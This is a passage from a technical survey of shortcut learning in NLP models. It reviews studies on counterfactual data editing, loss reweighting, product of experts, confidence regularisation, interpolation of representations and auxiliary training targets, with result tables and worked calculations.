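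Shinoda and colleagues conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer counterexamples. They also cite an earlier study of simple grammatical tasks that apparently found the opposite, with cues that are easier to extract needing more. The earlier study measured when a model makes few errors on counterexamples, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on counterexamples and on examples where the shortcut works. Equal scores are a stricter condition for some shortcuts than for others. For example, a question that repeats the passage's wording is probably easier for any reader, so even a model that ignored word matching might do better on such questions. The safest reading is that no fixed share of counterexamples works for every shortcut, and that a designer has to measure both scores while adding examples.

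### Counterfactual editing

Counterexamples are easier to write when the designer knows the shortcut. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to produce them without that knowledge in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

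When workers edit reviews to reverse the opinion, the edits break correlations that nobody has identified. Suppose "horror" appears in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. Workers have no reason to remove the word when they reverse the opinion, so the edited copies add 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones that contain it. The combined data have 100 of each, so "horror" no longer predicts the label. In practice, a linear classifier trained on the original and edited reviews stopped using "horror" and "romantic" as cues.

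To separate the effect of the edits from that of having more data, Kaushik and colleagues compared 1,700 reviews plus their edited copies with 3,400 ordinary reviews. These are the accuracies for BERT:

| Test set | 3,400 ordinary reviews | 1,700 ordinary reviews and 1,700 edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
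| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gain on edited reviews is the least convincing result because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits, following the same instructions. BERT classified reviews as original or edited with 77.3% accuracy, so the edits have a distinct style that a model could learn. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence because the editors wrote none of that text.

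For NLI, workers edited each SNLI pair four times. They changed the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise. When only the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, so the hypothesis alone does not indicate the label. A network that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on 8,300 pairs that included edited ones. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

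The editing was slow, taking a worker about five minutes per review and four per NLI sentence, and the whole project cost $10,778.

### Gains that stay within the edited pattern

On NLI, the edits removed a cue but did not produce a better model. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on MultiNLI, whose text comes from other sources. This model did better than one trained on only the 1,700 original pairs, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. It did worse than both on a test with "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis.

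Huang and colleagues suggest that the edited data's lower variety may explain the result. An edited copy repeats most of its original, so the edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary data of the same size. If editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, as they assume based on an earlier study, the money is better spent on new examples.

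Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that editing one relevant feature can make another look spurious. Suppose a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. A worker changes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" from entailment to contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". Both versions contain "two" but have opposite labels, so in this pair the number of children looks as irrelevant as a spurious feature would. The number is relevant, though, because another worker could have reversed the label by changing "two" to "three".

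They prove the point for a linear model with several core features and some spurious ones. If workers edit all the core features, the trained model ignores the spurious ones and becomes the ideal classifier. If they edit only some, the weights on the unedited core features also fall to zero. The model can then be further from the ideal than one trained without edits. In a simplified case, where the core and spurious features are equally informative, this happens whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal (measured by the squared distance of the class averages from zero).

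To test this on real edits, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each column in the table below is a test set made with one type of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed numbers or quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
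| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on a narrow type of edit improved on that type and got worse on the others in the table. Training on phrase replacement, a broader category, helped with more of the other types. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, training with word-replacement edits beat ordinary training on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples in that experiment were edits, so the rest may have kept the other features useful.

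Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose as the training set covered more types of edit, even though its size stayed the same. But the edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. With more data, ordinary SNLI pairs did better, because each new pair can add a new core feature, while workers keep making the same kinds of edit. Stronger pre-training also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% with the edits and 59.7% without them, a difference within the noise, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without.

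The edits strengthened some existing shortcuts. Workers often made a contradiction by inserting a negation, so negated hypotheses were more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. On MultiNLI pairs where a negated hypothesis is not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The link between word overlap and entailment also grew stronger.

The results for film reviews and NLI are compatible. The words film reviewers use to praise and criticize also appear in Amazon and Yelp reviews, so learning the edited words helps there too. An NLI label can depend on almost any word in either sentence, and a few thousand edits cover only a small share of the possibilities.

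### The case against balancing

Filtering and editing are both meant to produce data in which shortcuts don't work. Schwartz and Stanovsky argued in 2022 that this may be impossible. As with "camera" and "crying", a combination of words can predict the label even if no single word does. A designer who balanced every pair of words would still have to balance groups of three. The designer couldn't balance every combination, because a whole sentence is also a combination of words, and something in the input has to predict the label.

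Balancing removes the shortcuts that are easy to find and leaves the subtle ones, which researchers can't measure. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) therefore propose evaluating models by training them only on ordinary examples and testing them only on counterexamples. This split is meant to show which training methods can resist a shortcut. They do not recommend collecting biased data on purpose, and nobody would deploy a model trained this way.

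It requires a way to identify counterexamples automatically. One of their three methods groups training examples that a fine-tuned model represents similarly, then finds the most common label in each group. Examples with any other label count as counterexamples. They trained a large version of RoBERTa on each full dataset, on the ordinary examples alone, and on a random subset of the same size as the ordinary examples. This is how accurately each version labelled the counterexamples in the test data:

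| Dataset | Full training set | Random subset | Ordinary examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 71.9% | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 73.5% | 71.8% | 31.3% |
| WANLI | 60.2% | 59.2% | 25.8% |
| Adversarial NLI | 44.3% | 44.2% | 12.3% |

The random subsets show that the drop comes from losing the counterexamples rather than from having less data. The drop was as large for WANLI and Adversarial NLI, which their creators designed to contain fewer shortcuts, as for the older datasets. Training without counterexamples lowered the score on the ordinary MultiNLI test by only two points (from 90.4% to 88.4%), so that test would hardly have revealed the change.

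Putting a few counterexamples back into the training data helped a lot, but further gains took far more of them. Standard methods that change the loss did little or nothing when the data contained no identified counterexamples, which is unsurprising because they work by giving counterexamples more influence. This is a reason to look for supervision that doesn't depend on counterexamples.

### Three ways to change the loss

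A designer can instead keep all the data and reduce the influence of examples that a shortcut solves. Three common methods start from a bias-only model, such as one trained only on the hypothesis. For each training example, let p be the probability that this model assigns to the correct label. A high p means that the shortcut works on the example, and a low p suggests a counterexample. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) gives formulas for all three methods.

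**Reweighting** multiplies each example's ordinary loss by a weight:

weight = (1 − p) / (sum of 1 − p over the batch)

A batch is the set of examples that the model processes in one training step. If the shortcut is right on 90% of examples in a task with two labels, and the bias-only model is 90% confident in the shortcut's answer, each ordinary example gets a weight of 0.1 before division and each counterexample gets 0.9. There are nine ordinary examples for every counterexample, so the two groups have equal total weight, as in a balanced dataset.

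**Product of experts** multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Writing q for the main model's probability of the correct label, the two-label case is

combined probability = p × q / [p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of this combined probability, and training updates only the main model. After training, the designer uses only the main model.

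**Confidence regularisation** changes the target instead of the weight. A copy of the model first trains in the ordinary way and gives each label k a probability t_k. The main model then trains to match softened versions of those probabilities:

target for label k = t_k^(1 − p) / (sum of t^(1 − p) over the labels)

When p is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and the target approaches an even split, which trains the main model to make low-confidence predictions. The target stays almost unchanged when p is close to 0.

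Suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. If the bias-only model gives it 0.9, the products are 0.54 for the correct label and 0.04 for the other, so the combined probability of the correct label is 0.54/0.58 ≈ 0.93. The loss is then small, and the main model learns little from the example. If the bias-only model gives the correct label only 0.1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, and the combined probability is 0.06/0.42 ≈ 0.14. The main model then has to change a lot to reduce the loss.

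We can compare the methods by the size of the gradient with respect to the main model's score (the logarithm of its odds). In ordinary training, this size is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. The figures for confidence regularisation assume that the ordinarily trained copy gave the correct label a probability of 0.95, which makes the softened targets 0.57 and 0.93.

| Method | Push toward the correct label when p = 0.9 | Push when p = 0.1 |
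|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reweighting, before dividing by the batch sum | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Product of experts | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.03 | 0.33 |

The negative number means confidence regularisation slightly lowers the model's confidence on an example the shortcut solves. The target still favours the correct label, which should help the method preserve in-distribution accuracy.

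All three methods inherit the bias-only model's mistakes. If that model gets an example right for a legitimate reason, the methods discount what the main model should learn from the example. They also target only the shortcuts that the bias-only model can use.

### Weights from word counts

*Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) calculates weights directly from the words in the training data, without a bias-only model. A word counts as biased if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of its occurrences have the same label. In LCQMC, a Chinese dataset of question pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing, 27% of the words are biased by this definition, and 41% of the training examples contain at least one of them.

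Each biased word gets a score, which is its largest share with one label plus a small bonus for frequency. An example's score is usually the average over its biased words, and its weight is

weight = 1 − β × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The constant β sets how far the weight can fall. Examples without biased words keep a weight of 1. The Chinese word for "handy", for instance, occurs in 35 training pairs, 33 of which are labeled "same meaning", a share of 0.943. If scores run from 0.8 to 1, β is 0.5, and there is no frequency bonus, then a pair whose only biased word is "handy" gets a weight of about 0.64.

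The method also handles pairs that share many words, which suggests a match, but contain a word that suggests the opposite. It scores such a pair by its least biased word, so the pair keeps more of its weight.

The gains were small. BERT's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.2% on DuQM, a challenge set for question matching, and from 87.2% to 87.9% on LCQMC's own test. For BERT trained on SNLI, the score on HANS rose from 57.7% to 59.3%. Reweighting with a bias-only model gave 59.1%, and a second round of training on examples that BERT had learned and then forgotten gave 61.5%.

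On MultiNLI, the method had no significant effect, and the HANS score rose only from 52.0% to 52.2%. Just 993 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples contain a biased word as defined above. Du and colleagues' description of the dataset as relatively unbiased holds for single words but not for word overlap.

### Mixing ordinary examples with counterexamples

Instead of giving ordinary examples less weight, a designer can weaken the shortcut inside them. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, do this with a method called InterpoLL:

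1. They train a small auxiliary model on the task and treat the training examples it gets wrong as counterexamples.
2. For each ordinary example in a batch, they pick a random counterexample with the same label.
3. They mix the main model's internal representations of the two, taking a random share λ between 0 and 0.5 from the counterexample.
4. The main model predicts the label from the mixture, and training continues as usual. Counterexamples themselves stay unmixed.

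The mixed representation is

z = (1 − λ) × representation of the ordinary example + λ × representation of the counterexample

Suppose one number in the representation stands for the core feature and is +1 in both examples, because they have the same label. Another stands for the shortcut and is +1 in the ordinary example but −1 in the counterexample. Mixing the two with λ = 0.25 leaves the core feature at 1 and lowers the shortcut to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Real representations don't separate features this neatly, but mixing still preserves whatever the two examples share.

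The study compares InterpoLL with the loss-based methods and with group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever marked group has the highest loss. It uses BERT and averages each score over five runs.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora Question Pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 90.2% | 33.8% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 71.9% | 89.8% | 52.7% |
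| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 89.5% | 52.9% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 89.8% | 56.9% |

InterpoLL gains the most on both challenge sets and loses little on the ordinary tests, without anyone having to specify the shortcut. Confidence regularisation kept more in-distribution accuracy than product of experts, as expected from its softer targets. HANS scores are comparable only within one study, since BERT with ordinary training on MultiNLI scores 62.4% here but 52.0% in the Less-Learn-Shortcut tests.

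InterpoLL still reaches only 56.9% on PAWS, whereas BERT scored 85.0% after training on about 12,000 suitable pairs. When a designer knows the pattern and can write counterexamples, adding them to the training data still helps more than making better use of the few already there.

Korakakis and colleagues also tested variations of the method. Mixing with counterexamples that had a different label worked less well, as did letting λ go up to 1. Reversing the mixture, so that counterexamples took on features of ordinary examples, lowered accuracy on counterexamples. The choice of auxiliary model made little difference, and the method still scored 75.3% on HANS when it used the main model's own errors after two passes through the data instead. The method also helped larger models, up to a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, whose PAWS score rose from 51.2% to 65.1%.

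They then measured how easily a simple classifier could recover shortcut features from each trained model's representations. Overlap was easier to recover after product of experts or confidence regularisation than after ordinary training, so a model can use a shortcut less while still representing it clearly. Overlap was slightly harder to recover after InterpoLL, but the difference from ordinary training was within the error margins, so it is weak evidence that InterpoLL removes anything.

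With 5% of the training labels wrong, InterpoLL scored 64.8% on MultiNLI, while ordinary training fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. This drop is so large for so little noise that the result is hard to accept without repetition. Wrong labels are still a concern for methods of this kind, which use a model's errors to find counterexamples, because those errors don't distinguish counterexamples from mislabelled examples.

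### Moving from one shortcut to another

A higher score on HANS shows that a model relies less on overlap, but not what it relies on instead. Natural datasets make this hard to find out, because nobody knows all the shortcuts in them. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built six two-label tasks with exactly two planted shortcuts. Three use pairs of ten-number sequences and three use pairs of sentences:

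- **Greater number:** whether the first number of one sequence is larger than the first number of the other.
- **Sum:** whether the first five numbers of one sequence add up to more than the first five of the other.
- **Factorisation:** whether the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence is divisible by 7, 11 or 13.
- **Lexical inference:** whether two sentences differ by a synonym or an antonym, such as "sickness" and "illness".
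- **Logical inference:** whether a statement with "and" and "or" follows from a list of people doing something.
- **Commonsense inference:** whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders."

The known shortcut was a token associated with one label, such as an added "1" in a number sequence. The hidden shortcut was a match between the two inputs, such as the same final number in both sequences. Both were independent of the real task. The bias-only model used only the token and gave each label a probability of 0.5 when the token was absent, so the training methods had no information about the hidden shortcut.

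The researchers trained BERT with each method and measured how often its answers agreed with each shortcut. Agreement of 0.5 means that the shortcut has no influence, and 1 means that the model always follows it. Ordinary training produced agreement of between 0.85 and 0.99 with the token. Reweighting and product of experts brought this down to about 0.5 on all six tasks, so by the usual standard both had worked. Agreement with the hidden shortcut changed as follows:

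| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Factorisation | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Lexical inference | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Logical inference | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Reliance on the hidden shortcut rose on every task under reweighting and product of experts, and on lexical inference it went from 0.75 to about 1.00 with both. Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent across methods, but in their figures, confidence regularisation lowered reliance on three of the six tasks. That method trains a model to make uncertain predictions when the token appears, so the model gains less from learning another cue.

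The shift was largest on tasks that BERT could not do. On test examples without either shortcut, it scored about 50% on factorisation and commonsense inference, with or without the remedies. Once the token stops helping, a model that can't learn the task can lower its loss only by using the hidden shortcut. On the greater-number task, which BERT could do, reliance on the hidden shortcut rose only slightly.

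None of the remedies improved accuracy much elsewhere. Accuracy on lexical inference was 67.6% with ordinary training, 67.1% with reweighting, 70.1% with product of experts and 66.6% with confidence regularisation. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiments with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT, and report that their conclusions held.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about images in *MiMu*. They trained models on pictures in which backgrounds, added watermarks or both were correlated with the label. The models relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and when both were present, their performance on shifted data usually fell between their performance with each shortcut alone. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut could make a model rely on a stronger one and perform worse than before. They propose discouraging overconfident answers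 and randomly masking parts of the model's attention, so that it can't rely on a single region or word.

Ravichander and colleagues also used the lexical task to compare the methods under different conditions, this time adding filtering. As the share of biased examples grew, filtering's performance fell the most, because it left fewer examples to train on. Reweighting and product of experts worked better with more data. When the researchers added wrong labels, models trained ordinarily or with confidence regularisation relied more on the token, while models trained with the other methods relied more on the hidden shortcut. Models trained with filtering relied on the hidden shortcut the most, because filtering had removed every example with the token.

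To find out whether removing all the shortcuts would be enough, they built versions of the six tasks in which the token was the only one. The three remedies again brought agreement with it close to 0.5 in most cases. These are the accuracies on test examples without the token:

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 79.6% |
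| Sum | 85.3% | 83.2% | 69.8% | 79.0% |
| Factorisation | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Lexical inference | 72.1% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Logical inference | 99.9% | 90.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

Only the greater-number task shows a clear benefit. On the two hardest tasks, accuracy stayed at chance even when no other shortcut could explain the failure. Current models easily resolve pronouns like the one in the sniper example, so the commonsense result is little evidence about them. But the same mechanism would apply to any task that is too hard for a model, because discouraging a wrong rule gives the model no information about the right one.

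## Auxiliary targets for classifiers

An auxiliary target can give a model some information about the right rule. During training, the model predicts both the task's label and the auxiliary target, and the training procedure minimises a joint loss:

joint loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The constant λ sets the weight of the auxiliary target. Both predictions are usually computed from the same internal representation of the input, and each has its own small output layer, called a head. After training, the designer can discard the auxiliary head and use the rest as an ordinary classifier.

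A model that only counts shared words can reach a low task loss. If it must also name the payer, as in the doctor and actor example, its auxiliary loss stays high, so the joint loss rules out solutions that ignore the core feature.

An auxiliary target can also make the core feature easier to learn. In the two-feature example, the gradients shrank once the shortcut gave the right answer on ordinary examples. An auxiliary target that the shortcut cannot predict keeps producing gradients on those examples. Once the representation encodes the payer, the task head only has to extract it.

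Other auxiliary losses penalise the shortcut directly, by rising whenever the model's representation or answer changes with the shortcut.

| Method | What the model must do besides predicting the label | How it could counter a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks | Predict the labels of other datasets | Makes the core feature easier to learn |
| Reconstruction | Recover hidden or distorted parts of the input | Rules out ignoring the core feature, if the shared part of the model is limited |
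| Attention supervision | Attend to the words that people mark as important | Rules out ignoring the core feature |
| Writing explanations | Produce a reason for the label | Rules out ignoring the core feature |
| Shortcut labels | Represent examples alike whatever their shortcut value | Penalises the shortcut |
| Consistency training | Give the same answer with and without a cue | Penalises the shortcut |

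### Limiting what the tasks share

A large model may have enough capacity to learn the core feature for the auxiliary target and still use the shortcut for the task. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues reproduced this problem in a small linear model in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023). Each example had a core feature centred on +1 or −1, depending on the label, and a shortcut feature centred on the same value in 900 of the 1,000 examples and on the opposite value in the rest. The core feature had a higher variance (0.6, against 0.1 for the shortcut), which tends to make a classifier favour the shortcut.

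As the auxiliary task, they added random noise to both features and trained the model to recover the originals. If the model handles each feature separately, the best it can do is multiply the noisy value by

weight = (variance + 1) / (variance + 1 + noise variance)

With a noise variance of 1, the weight is 1.6/2.6 ≈ 0.62 for the core feature and 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.52 for the shortcut, so this task favours the core feature. The two tasks shared a layer that multiplied each feature by a number, and Kulkarni and colleagues fixed the total size of the two numbers. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of label and shortcut.

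| Training | Total size 0.1 | Total size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 64.2% | 48.3% |
| Task and reconstruction | 94.0% | 0.0% |

With a small total, any weight on the shortcut leaves less for the core feature. With a large one, the model can reconstruct both features and still classify by the shortcut. The example also shows a weakness of reconstruction as a remedy. It favours whichever feature varies more, which is the core feature here but could be the shortcut in other data.

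For real text, Kulkarni and colleagues trained BERT to predict hidden words in the task's own examples, as it does in pre-training, and penalised large values in the shared representation. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.7% on MultiNLI, where groups were defined by the label and the presence of a negation, and from 61.3% to 68.2% on CivilComments. Group DRO, which requires a group label for every training example, reached 78.0% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments.

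Tests on a small subset of CivilComments give the theory mixed support. Without group labels, training the model to predict hidden words raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3% without the penalty, but only to 53.7% with it. These averages are uncertain because individual runs varied by several points. Using group labels only to choose among trained models had a larger effect, raising worst-group accuracy under ordinary training from 51.6% to 67.4%. The method also needs a pre-trained model, because a small labelled dataset has too little text for a model to learn hidden-word prediction from scratch.

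### Related tasks

Labels from another dataset are often the easiest auxiliary target to obtain, since they already exist. *AANG* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2022) gives some theoretical guidance on which to choose. It derives an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data, and this limit falls as the auxiliary task's gradients become more similar to the main task's. However, the result applies to new data of the same kind as the training data, and an auxiliary task with identical gradients would favour the same shortcut. A good auxiliary task must therefore also require the core feature while rewarding the shortcut less strongly than the main task does.

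Natural language inference (NLI) and paraphrase identification both require comparing the meanings of two sentences, and word overlap is a shortcut in both. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained models on the two tasks together, with a separate head for each dataset and equal weights in the loss. To improve NLI on MultiNLI, they added SNLI, Quora Question Pairs and PAWS. To improve paraphrase identification on Quora, they added MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS. The training data never included the challenge set for the task being improved.

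| Test set | BERT, one task | BERT, joint training | RoBERTa, one task | RoBERTa, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.5% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 86.4% |
| HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| PAWS, Quora questions | 36.1% | 45.9% | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| PAWS, Wikipedia sentences | 46.9% | 52.0% | 49.6% | 57.7% |

Joint training lowered in-distribution accuracy by at most one point. It helped both BERT and RoBERTa on PAWS, but only BERT on HANS. A larger version of RoBERTa also did not improve on HANS, scoring 75.7% with joint training and 77.1% without. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's longer pre-training already lets it learn enough from the counterexamples in MultiNLI.

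The PAWS scores are hard to interpret on their own. About 69% of the Quora-based pairs are not paraphrases, so a model that never answered "paraphrase" would score about 69%, higher than any model in the table. BERT without pre-training scored 40.6%, more than pre-trained BERT's 36.1%, although it was much worse on ordinary Quora pairs. A gain of a few points might therefore come from answering "paraphrase" less often.

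Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from the training data. In Quora, these were 228 pairs with exactly the same words but different meanings, about 0.06% of the dataset. In MultiNLI, they were 727 non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis used only words from the premise. (McCoy and colleagues' smaller count of 261 presumably reflects a different way of matching words.) For comparison, they also removed equal numbers of random examples. These are the scores of jointly trained BERT on the Quora-based PAWS pairs:

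| Examples removed | From Quora, the main task | From MultiNLI, the auxiliary task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Random examples | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Counterexamples | 38.2% | 44.3% |

Removing 228 counterexamples from the main task eliminated most of the gain from joint training, while removing 727 from the auxiliary task made little difference. Tu and colleagues conclude that joint training helps a model learn from the main task's counterexamples. The evidence for this is good, but they compare the jointly trained model's 38.2% without the 228 counterexamples to the 36.1% of a single-task model trained with them. A single-task model trained without them might score lower, so a few points of the gain may not depend on these counterexamples.

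The benefit did not come mainly from including another challenge set. Leaving HANS out of the joint training lowered the PAWS score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MultiNLI lowered it by 3.6. The HANS score fell by 3.6 points without PAWS, 5.0 without Quora and 1.3 without SNLI. PAWS has only a sixth as many examples as Quora, so it may have helped more per example, but scores varied by about as much as these differences from one run to the next.

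BERT's gains on HANS were also largest where MultiNLI has the most counterexamples. About 85% of MultiNLI's 727 counterexamples contradict the general overlap rule but don't fall under the more specific subsequence or constituent rules. Joint training raised BERT's accuracy on the general overlap part of HANS from 75.8% to 89.5%, but by only 2.8 points on the constituent part and 0.4 on the subsequence part.

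### Pre-training and longer fine-tuning

Counterexamples also explain much of the benefit of pre-training. Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with the most word overlap before fine-tuning. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pre-trained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. RoBERTa's larger version held up slightly better than the others, but all the models depended on the counterexamples.

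PAWS seems to need more training examples than HANS. Models trained directly on HANS quickly reached 100% accuracy on it, but models trained on PAWS had difficulty reaching 90% even with 11,990 examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 for HANS, and their grammar is more complex.

Longer fine-tuning helps for a related reason. BERT's in-distribution accuracy stopped rising after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS rose until about the tenth. On MultiNLI pairs with high overlap but no entailment, the training loss took more than 15 passes to approach zero. The two-feature model's reliance on the shortcut also weakened late in training, because there were few counterexamples. Stopping training when in-distribution accuracy levels off may therefore preserve a shortcut that longer training would have weakened. Tu and colleagues trained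 their single-task models for up to 20 passes, so the gains from joint training are not just a result of stopping those models too early.

Training on related tasks also depends on counterexamples, so it helps little when the main dataset has almost none. Explanations could help then, because even an ordinary example has a reason for its label.

### Attention to marked words

BERT puts a special token at the start of each sentence pair and classifies the pair from its final representation of that token. It builds that representation from the other tokens in several parallel parts called attention heads. In each head, every token has an attention weight that sets how much it contributes, and the head's weights add up to 1.

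In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained attention weights on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which crowd workers explained each label and marked the words that mattered. For example, given the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", a worker explained the contradiction by writing that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims.

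Leaving out common words such as "a" and "he", the explanation shares "dog", "swims" and "sleeping" with the pair. "Dog" occurs in both sentences, so there are four matching tokens. Each gets a target of 0.25, and every other token gets 0. The auxiliary loss for one attention head is

attention loss = sum over all tokens of (attention weight − target)²

A head with a weight of 0.8 on a full stop and 0.05 on each of the four words has a loss of 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80. One that divides its attention equally among the four has a loss of 0. Stacey and colleagues supervised three of the twelve heads in the last layer, which worked better than supervising all of them. They averaged the accuracy over 25 runs:

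| Test set | BERT | BERT with attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| HANS | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| Adversarial NLI | 31.8% | 31.4% |

The gains are small but extend beyond SNLI, whereas most earlier attempts to train on these explanations had not improved accuracy on other datasets. The largest gain is on HANS, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing seven datasets. DeBERTa, a stronger model, gained only 0.1 points on SNLI.

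Attention supervision probably helped by making the model use the premise more and rely less on cues in the hypothesis. In ordinary BERT, the premise and the marker after it received 23% of the last layer's attention. When Stacey and colleagues supervised all twelve heads, the share rose to 51%.

Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, report larger gains with a method that also uses attention, but most of the improvement does not come from attention. They used EZ-Reader, a computer model of eye movements, to estimate how long a reader would look at each word, rather than collecting marks from people. Since EZ-Reader takes only the text as input, its estimates cannot depend on which words justify the label.

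The method trains the model's attention to match the estimated reading times. It also flags words as shortcuts if they correlate with a label more strongly when weighted by the model's attention than when weighted by the reader's. A second copy of the model then learns from the first copy's predictions. On examples with many shortcut words, the method makes those predictions less confident by raising the temperature, a constant that divides the first copy's scores before they become probabilities. If the scores for two labels are 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the first label a probability of 0.98, and a temperature of 3 gives it 0.79.

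| Version of the method | HANS | PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 61.5% | 23.2% |
| Full method | 70.1% | 52.7% |
| Without the attention loss | 68.9% | 46.4% |
| Without the example-by-example temperature | 64.2% | 35.0% |

Removing the attention loss lowered the HANS score by 1.2 points, while using the same temperature for every example lowered it by 5.9. The method therefore works mainly like confidence regularisation.

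### Writing explanations

A model that generates text can learn to write out the whole explanation. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters to give a label and then an explanation. Because the label comes first, the explanation cannot influence it at test time, so any benefit must come from training on explanations.

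They trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI examples and compared each model trained with explanations to one trained only on the labels. With little data, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust. With more data, explanations tended to make most of these models less robust, particularly on test pairs where common cues such as word overlap or the word "sleeping" point to the wrong label. The largest BART model was an exception. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every amount of data, though the larger one improved on some other measures.

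Results were less consistent for commonsense questions, where most of the gains were no larger than their margins of error. That dataset has few cues to exploit. Ross and colleagues found 43 words significantly correlated with its answers, compared with 3,496 cues in SNLI. They also found that larger models usually benefited more than smaller ones in the same family. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about current models.

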